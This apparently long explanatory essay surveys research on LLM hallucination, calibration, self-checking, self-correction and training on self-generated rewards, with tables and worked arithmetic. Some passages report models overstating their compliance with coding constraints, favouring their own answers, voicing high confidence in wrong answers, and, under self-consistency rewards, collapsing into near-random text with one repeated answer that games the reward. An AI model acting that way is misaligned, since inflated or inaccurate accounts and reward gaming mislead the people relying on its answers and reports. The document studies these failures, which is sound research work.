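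Suppose the training text never mentions a certain man's birthday, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability and never answers "I don't know". There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It therefore misjudges every valid item, which is half the test, and δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

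Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much had not been seen at all.

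References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, but models have often invented them. The rule does not explain this because it only sets a minimum. The later *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

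Errors are still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a table and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its output would not match the distribution of its training text. The 2026 version concludes that a model that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated. This is true of δ, which concerns how closely generated text matches training text. But such a model need not give misleading confidence. It could answer only when it is right, say it is certain, and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

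### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing factual errors.

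Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore put the less reliable one first. This example doesn't show how much benchmarks influence what developers build, and OpenAI did release a model that declined to answer most of these questions.

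The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3 × (1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is 0.2 at 80%, 0 at 75% and −0.6 at 60%, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is above the threshold.

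Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. Stating the penalty also lets researchers check whether a model becomes more cautious as errors become more costly, without asking it to give its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, which is that people using a model rarely state a threshold. A model that is cautious only when the question includes a scoring rule would not help them much.

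### Agreement among repeated answers

Counting repeated answers works even when the token probabilities are hidden. A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, takes the most common answer and treats its share as the confidence. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in 2024, takes the other answers into account too. After grouping the answers by meaning, it adds up, over all the groups:

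semantic entropy = −sum of (share of the group × log₂ of that share)

It is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. Suppose the woman asks ten times when the next total eclipse will be visible from Luxor:

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Majority share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027, ten times | 100% | 0 |
| 2 August 2027 six times, 22 July 2028 three times, another date once | 60% | 1.30 |
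| 2 August 2027 six times, four other dates once each | 60% | 1.77 |
| 22 July 2028, ten times | 100% | 0 |

The middle rows have the same majority share, but the entropy is lower when the model has one main alternative than when the other answers are scattered. Grouping is essential because ten different phrasings of one date would otherwise have an entropy of 3.32, the same as ten different dates.

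Agreement can reduce errors substantially. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on four models from leading developers. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and if not, the model gave no answer. The error rates below are accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1:

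| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, when two must agree | Wrong, when two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the requirement kept about 86% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, which multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.7. The share of its answers that were right rose from 53% to 75%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the requirement kept about 92% of the right answers but also 67% of the wrong ones, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4. The same check on the same questions can therefore be much more useful for one model than for another.

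### Errors that repeat

The last row of the eclipse table shows the main weakness of these methods. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its majority share is 100% and its semantic entropy is 0, just as if it were right every time. Many of the errors that remained in the February 2026 experiment must be of this kind, since the model gave a wrong answer and then judged its second answer consistent with it.

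Whether errors repeat depends on what causes them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, none of them in the right season. When a model has no information about a date, its guesses vary, so a second answer is likely to differ from the first and show that the first was unreliable. They also asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has one. A majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer, and more votes would probably not have helped.

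The model probably repeats the counting error because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spells the word out and counts correctly. Misconceptions in the training text can also cause repeated errors. Kumārila's view that repeating a cognition adds nothing to it is right about errors like these, but it is too strong for guesses that vary from one answer to the next.

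Good calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model's few confident errors may all be about one topic, such as eclipses in Egypt.

### How informative stated confidence is

A model's stated confidence can be very far from its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, and its leaderboard reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues noted that most models had calibration errors above 70% at a time when every model answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A model that is right on 20% of questions must typically claim about 90% confidence to have an error that large.

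The experiments with stated penalties test whether a model holds back when its answer is likely to be wrong, which is closer to what a user needs. Telling the models about the penalty helped. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so these models would make fewer errors on everyday questions, but overconfidence matters more on hard questions because people most need a warning there.

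Even well-calibrated wording may not help a reader find mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps someone judge its answer. Their measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a reader who accepts everything scores no better than chance. They mostly used other models as readers, after comparing the models' judgements with those of 19 students on maths problems. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without explanations and 81% with them.

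Rewording the explanations to express calibrated confidence did not reliably help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding new information did. For factual questions, this information came from an external fact-check. For maths, it came from comparing the explanation with the model's other attempts at the problem, which can reveal an inconsistency that isn't visible in a single attempt. Like other uses of repeated answers, this comparison fails if every attempt contains the same mistake.

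Zhu and colleagues also found that preference training can make errors harder to spot. They looked at wrong answers from one 8-billion-parameter model that readers had accepted without an explanation. Before preference training, the model's explanations led readers to recognize 72% of such answers as wrong, compared with 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations had removed signs of error.

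### Predicting success before answering

A model that could tell in advance which questions it would get wrong could pass them to a stronger model or a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters could do this. Each model read a maths or science question and had to choose, without attempting an answer, whether to solve it or delegate it. To determine which choice was correct, each model also tried every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

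The models' choices were scored by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the two choices and averages the results, with 1 being a perfect score. Without special training, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.74 on maths and between 0.42 and 0.55 on science. Prompting alone therefore did not reliably get a model to recognise its limits. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices, the scores were between 0.75 and 0.89 on maths and between 0.57 and 0.69 on science, and the models solved problems about as well as before.

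For one 4-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting success on maths:

| Method | Needs an answer first? | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using the question alone, without training | no | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in one answer | yes | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy of five answers | yes | 0.75 |
| Agreement among five answers | yes | 0.78 |
| Choice before answering, after reinforcement learning | no | 0.80 |

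Without training, seeing an answer made a large difference. The trained model did slightly better before answering than the other methods did afterwards, and it needed only about 151 tokens to make its choice. Using the lowest token probability worked nearly as well as sampling five full answers, so repeated sampling may not be worth the extra computation for developers who have access to that probability.

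A model can predict its overall success rate well and still be bad at picking out the questions it will fail. One version of the same model, trained to imitate explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every question. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct choice 87.8% of the time.

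The maths results also use a generous standard for success. A question counts as solvable if the model gets it right once in five attempts, so the model can correctly decide to solve a question and still get it wrong four times out of five.

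## Asking a model whether its own answer is right

After a model answers a question, anyone can show it the answer and ask whether the answer is right. This takes one more prompt and needs no outside source. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

### The probability of "True"

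"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" shows a model its own answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and takes the probability the model assigns to "A" as its confidence in the answer. This probability is called P(True).

The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming and predicting the missing end of a passage. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, so the ability to judge answers seemed to improve faster than the ability to produce them. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Twenty examples made calibration much better but helped discrimination less, so they mainly corrected the scale of the probabilities.

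Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. This would be expected if a model's mistakes are the wrong answers it rates as most plausible. Kadavath and colleagues improved judgements on short-answer questions by showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was right. This gives the model some of the information that counting repeated answers would provide. It helped less when the answers were long.

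Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested one post-trained model and found it badly calibrated, though flattening its probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this. A chat user can't make that adjustment to a written "yes", and needs to know how often wrong answers get a "yes".

### Answer, verify, correct

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured exactly this at Google DeepMind. They put 7,227 trivia questions from a set called TriviaQA to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each question went through three steps:

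1. The model gives a short answer without any reasoning and picks one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt shows the question and "Your answer", and asks for a single letter, Y or N, to say whether the answer is correct.
3. A last prompt adds this verdict and asks what the model believes the correct answer to be.

The system always took the most probable token, so a new answer in the third step could not be the result of random sampling.

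Gemma was right 75.5% of the time at first and 79.2% after revision. In the second step it endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both cases, only about a third of the new answers were right.

At these rates, about 245 of every 1,000 answers were wrong at first. The model changed roughly 119 of them and got 35 to 40 of those right, about the same as the net gain of 37. Revision therefore changed very few right answers to wrong ones.

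It is less clear that checking caused the improvement. The first prompt forbade reasoning but the last one did not, and the revised answers often included some, so Gemma might have done better only because it could write out its reasoning. Grading could also have contributed. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed with a plain text comparison for 93% of first answers but only 84% of the longer second ones. Kumaran and colleagues saw no systematic bias, but even slightly lenient marking of long answers would matter when the whole gain is 3.7 points.

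### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

The verdicts themselves are easier to interpret. Applying the rates of 98% and 68% to 1,000 answers gives the following:

| Verdict | Right answers (755) | Wrong answers (245) | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 740 | 167 | 82% |
| "No" | 15 | 78 | 16% |

Before the check, an answer had about a 76% chance of being right. A "yes" raises this only to 82%, while a "no" lowers it to 16%. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.98 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.4, and a "no" divides them by 0.32 ÷ 0.02, or 16. The factor of 16 is rough because it depends on a very small rate, the share of right answers that Gemma rejected. If that share were 2.5% instead of 2%, a "no" would divide the odds by about 13.

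This self-check can therefore give strong reason to doubt an answer but only weak assurance that one is right. If these figures applied to the woman with the eclipse date, a "yes" would leave an 18% chance that the date is wrong, which is too high for a nonrefundable fare. A "no" would be an excellent reason to check an almanac but a poor reason to accept the model's next date, since about two thirds of Gemma's replacements for wrong answers were also wrong.

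Kumārila's rule has a similar asymmetry. He held that later agreement adds nothing to a cognition, but a single defeater removes its validity. With Gemma, agreement does add something, though only six percentage points. More importantly, Kumārila's rule covers every cognition because it is about what a person may accept, whereas Gemma's asymmetry exists only because the model seldom answers "no" and almost never does so about a right answer. If a model rejected a third of its right answers, its "no" would be a weak defeater.

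Gemma's "no" seldom comes with the right answer, unlike the closer look that reveals a shell. Gemma also never answers "no" for 167 of the 245 errors, so the absence of a "no" is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The 82% and 16% come from one model on one task. Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where "neither" was the right label, 59% of Gemma's first answers were correct, and it endorsed 55% of the correct answers and 34% of the incorrect ones. By the same arithmetic, a "yes" raises the chance that an answer is right from 59% to 70%, and a "no" lowers it only to 50%. Discarding every rejected answer, as the trivia results might suggest, would here remove about as many right answers as wrong ones.

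### First-order and second-order confidence

A model can reject an answer that it has just produced as the most probable one. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order system, the same signal selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the completed answer and can disagree with the process that chose it. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and realise on hearing it that it is wrong.

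They go too far in arguing that a first-order system could never detect its own errors, because its confidence is always highest for the answer it chose. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 20%, and a system with access to that figure could rightly conclude that its answer was probably wrong. However, it could not rank another answer above the one it gave.

The experiment supports the second-order account better than the argument does. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities did not predict which ones it would later reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated in the first step predicted this fairly well (0.74). So the stated confidence must have drawn on something other than the token probabilities.

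The researchers then looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, at the line break directly after the answer. The model processes this line break before it reaches the instruction to verify. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted the coming "Y" or "N" with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of visible signals. For wrong answers alone, the figures were 0.96 and 0.72. The model has mostly computed its verdict before it is asked for one, and its stated confidence expresses only part of that verdict.

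These figures are for predicting the model's verdict, which is often wrong. The classifier's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model leaned towards "Y" or "N", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A monitor built on the classifier would therefore repeat most of the model's mistakes in judging its own answers. The only thing the classifier could predict about correctness that visible signals couldn't was whether a changed answer would turn out right, and its AUROC for that was 0.61, not far above chance.

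To test whether the model uses these activations, Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer in the second prompt, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations only at the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability. Disabling that position in an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

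Nyāya philosophers held that knowing anything about a cognition takes a second cognition, and asking a model to check its own answer similarly adds a second process. This process uses the same weights as the first, so although it can catch a wrong answer when the model has learned the right one, it will probably repeat a misconception learned in training.

### Leniency towards its own answers

To test whether Gemma accepts its own answers more readily because they are its own, Kumaran and colleagues asked it to judge answers it had not written. GPT-4o supplied three false answers to each of 1,929 questions: one plausible, one clearly wrong and one from an unrelated field. The prompt now called each one "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible false answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to the same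 set of questions.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this leniency in one place to a bias specific to answers that the model generated, and in another to the difficulty of the judgement. The second explanation is easier to defend because the comparison is uneven. Gemma's own wrong answers come only from the questions it gets wrong, while GPT-4o's false answers cover all the questions, most of which Gemma can answer. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can easily reject "Lyon". A fairer test would use only the questions that Gemma gets wrong and compare its answers with equally tempting mistakes by another model.

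Other evidence points to real favouritism. In November 2026, for example, the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. For someone who wants an answer checked, how often a model endorses its own mistakes matters more than why. Describing the answer as somebody else's does little to lower that rate, since Gemma still endorsed well over half of its own mistakes when the prompt no longer said whose they were.

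Models also overrate their own work on matters that a simple program can check. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 models to write software under constraints, such as not using a certain library. The models reported more compliance than a rule-based program found. They could state a constraint correctly in a plan and then violate it in the code. Violations were most common where a constraint conflicted with the model's usual approach.

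### Using the verdict to rank answers

Even if a model endorses most of its answers, it may endorse the right ones more strongly. Phalod tested this by comparing P(True) with two scores that require no second prompt. The questions were multiple-choice, and the model assigned a probability to each token of each option. One score averages the logarithms of these probabilities and the other adds them up. The models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, answered science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

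| Model | Science: average | Science: self-check | Science: sum | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

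On science questions, the self-check was very useful for some models. A user of Qwen-7B who tolerated a 10% error rate could keep 46% of the answers by relying on the self-check, 33% by relying on the sum and 1% by relying on the average. On questions about misconceptions, the sum did better than the self-check for all five models. TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.36 there, which means it tended to give wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

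The wording of the check also mattered. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's score on misconceptions rose from 0.55 to 0.62. The DeepSeek model's poor results should probably not count for much, because it was trained to write out its reasoning and this experiment didn't let it. It answered only 28% of the science questions correctly, hardly better than guessing among four options.

All five models are small, but much stronger ones can also be confident in the wrong answers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to the writer's age and sex. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly with an average confidence of 88%. Five of the six models were at least as confident in their wrong matches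 as in their right ones. Lee used only three texts, chosen because a teenager had written the most formal one, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Lee also told the models the true ages and asked what had misled them. One model cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, although it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when judging without help. Explaining an error well after someone else has pointed it out is no evidence that a model could have found the error itself.

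### The early record of self-correction

In self-correction, a model criticises its answer and then writes a new one. Several papers in 2023 reported large improvements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the improvements disappeared in a fair test. After one round of revision, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems, and Llama-2 from 62% to 43.5%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

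Some of the earlier papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same everyday questions. Another paper had given the model fuller instructions for revising than for its first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, higher than any score revision had achieved, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

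They also objected that revision uses several responses, so it should be compared with a method that uses the same number. They tested a version of revision in which three copies of a model criticise one another. Using nine responses, this version solved 83.0% of the school maths problems, while a majority vote over nine independent responses solved 88.2%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, let GPT-4 propose a solution, criticise it and try again for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles, colouring the points of a graph so that no linked pair has the same colour, and planning. Self-criticism made the results worse in almost every case, because GPT-4 often rejected valid solutions. This is the opposite of Gemma's fault, and it makes a "no" much less informative. The results improved substantially when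 a reliable program checked the solutions instead. Most of that improvement remained when Stechly and colleagues dropped the criticism and just repeated the original prompt until the program accepted a solution, so the program helped mainly by showing when to stop.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers by prompting itself for feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can verify one at a time. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training on examples of correction.

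### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback, and revision improved the average score on every set of tasks. Revision helped most with logic puzzles called SAT, which list conditions such as "A is true or B is false". The solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that all the conditions hold. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the list.

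The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts of changed answers.

| Model | Puzzles solved, before and after | Exam questions right, before and after | Right exam answers broken | Wrong exam answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% | 10% |
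| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11% → 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 13.5% → 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for the puzzles, 2.5 for the exam) | 97% → 100% | 34% → 35% | 27% | 16% |

The puzzle results are strong evidence that these models can check their work when checking consists of small steps they can carry out. The models fixed at least half of their wrong solutions and broke almost none of the right ones.

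The exam results are much weaker evidence, even though every score went up. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p) × (share of wrong answers fixed) − p × (share of right answers broken)

Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers, but its score still rose because it started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 50% of its answers right would end with about 18% right. So a higher score after revision does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since changing answers almost indiscriminately can help when most of them are wrong. On the exam, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made statistically significant gains.

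Stav and colleagues also found that the benefit of revision depended on the task, in their case within a large collection of reasoning problems. Other models rated how easy it is to verify answers to each type of problem, and revision helped more on the types rated easier. It helped little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film. In Codenames, a word game in which players give a partner one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and did worse as a result. The experiments did not compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of responses, so Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still applies.

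*The Calibration Floor* (2026) identifies formatting as another source of apparent gains. A grading program has to find the final answer in a model's text. If it can't find the answer in the first reply but can in the second, the score rises even though the model has corrected only its format. The paper separates this effect from actual self-correction and warns that for small and medium-sized models, repaired formatting can be mistaken for self-correction.

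### Why repeated revision does damage

A model that revises its answer until it accepts it has several chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied such a system at Meta with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges the result. If it rejects the result, it looks for the first faulty step and restarts from just before it. It then judges the new result in the same way.

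When the researchers told the models which results were wrong, revision worked well, with gains of 20 to 40%. The models were fairly good at locating an error they had been told about, but much worse at judging whether there was one. When they had to judge their own results, revision made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. By the formula above, revision at these rates would help a model only if fewer than about 36% of its first answers were right.

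Taking nine verdicts on each answer did not solve the problem. When a single "wrong" verdict was enough to trigger a revision, the system made 21.4% of the right answers wrong and fixed 8.1% of the wrong ones. When all nine verdicts had to be "wrong", it made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and fixed 3.5% of the wrong ones. Changing the threshold affected how readily the models rejected answers, but it didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

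A series of revisions did more good than harm when it ended with the model accepting a result. When the model rejected a result but could not find a faulty step, the revisions had broken 51% of the answers that were right at first, and when it was still rejecting results as it ran out of attempts, they had broken 77%. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that discards all the revisions in these two cases and returns to the first answer. With it, the system fixed more answers than it broke at nearly every round, and it did better than two older methods of self-correction for every model except the smallest.

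The safeguard resembles validity by default, since Kumārila also let a first cognition stand again when its defeater failed. The engineers have a further reason for the safeguard, one that Kumārila did not need. A long run of rejections is a sign that the judge is unreliable on the question, and their measurements show that the first answer is then the better choice.

### Models that check while they reason

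The early negative findings still hold in part. Stav and colleagues' puzzle results refute the claim that models in general still fail to correct their reasoning without outside help. But simply asking a model to look again can still do harm when the answer is hard to verify, and the old warnings about unfair comparisons apply to new experiments too.

The early experiments are also less relevant now because they asked the model to review a finished answer, whereas current reasoning models often go back and correct themselves before answering. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such models have learned to act on the internal error signal they found in Gemma. Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro gained little from revision partly because it had already corrected itself while reasoning. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither group tested them. A test would have to compare the same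 model with and without this backtracking, keeping the length of its reasoning equal.

If the suggestions are right, the remaining errors are mainly ones the model cannot detect. This would fit a result by Li (2026), reported by Lee, that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. Asking a reasoning model "Are you sure?" may then prompt it to repeat a check that its answer has already passed.

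## Training on a model's own verdict and training on checked answers

Developers can also use a model's verdict on its own answers to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For maths, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Known answers are expensive and get harder to obtain as models approach expert level, so several groups have replaced them with the model's own confidence or its most common answer.

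### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Intuitor algorithm in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward is its "self-certainty". Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are, on average over the solution's tokens, from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. It is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Training makes solutions with above-average self-certainty for that problem more likely and the others less likely.

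Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a set of 7,500 maths problems with different rewards:

| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with the known answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
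| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, the self-generated rewards worked nearly as well as known answers, and on code, self-certainty worked better. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with judging answers. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths, but before training it had responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training on confidence taught it to write readable answers to problems it must already have been largely able to solve.

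### The most common answer as the reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of maths problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

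Single answers from the trained models were more accurate than majority votes from the original models, so the original model's majority vote does not limit what this training can achieve. The labels change during training and can improve as the model does.

The method's success on AIME is more surprising, because only 37% of the labels were right at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight attempts give 3, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The label is 3, which is wrong, but six of the attempts correctly get a reward of 0, so three quarters of the rewards are correct. This doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the only answer that training makes more likely in this example is 3.

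*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, found that a model can improve without correct labels. The researchers trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was usually wrong. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to those problems but improved on other maths tests.

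Training may help partly by making answers more concise. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of the earlier responses may have been cut off by the 3,072-token limit. Ding (2026) also notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards can improve some base models. A higher score after training on self-generated rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model's verdicts were right.

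*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards based on a model's internal signals do little for models already trained to follow instructions. This would make sense if much of the benefit came from tidier answers. The result doesn't hold for every such model and method, though. Zuo and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an instruction-trained model, from 53.8% to 64.5% by training it with its own most common answers.

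### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer, rewarding answers that matched its own most common answer. On a set of about 17,400 hard maths problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on known answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while its reward rose sharply. By the end it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximises the reward because identical answers always match.

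He et al. tested five kinds of self-generated reward, mostly on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and found that nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. How it failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. The model degraded more slowly when the reward was based on self-certainty or its most common answer.

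Sharpening is the name He and colleagues give to the underlying process, which they explain with a simple calculation. If the most common answer to a problem stays the same, each idealised round of training multiplies its odds by a constant. Suppose the constant is 2 and the answer starts with a probability of 40%. Its probability rises to 57% after one round, 73% after two and 84% after three, whether or not the answer is right. A good check would also raise the odds, but here they rise without any check.

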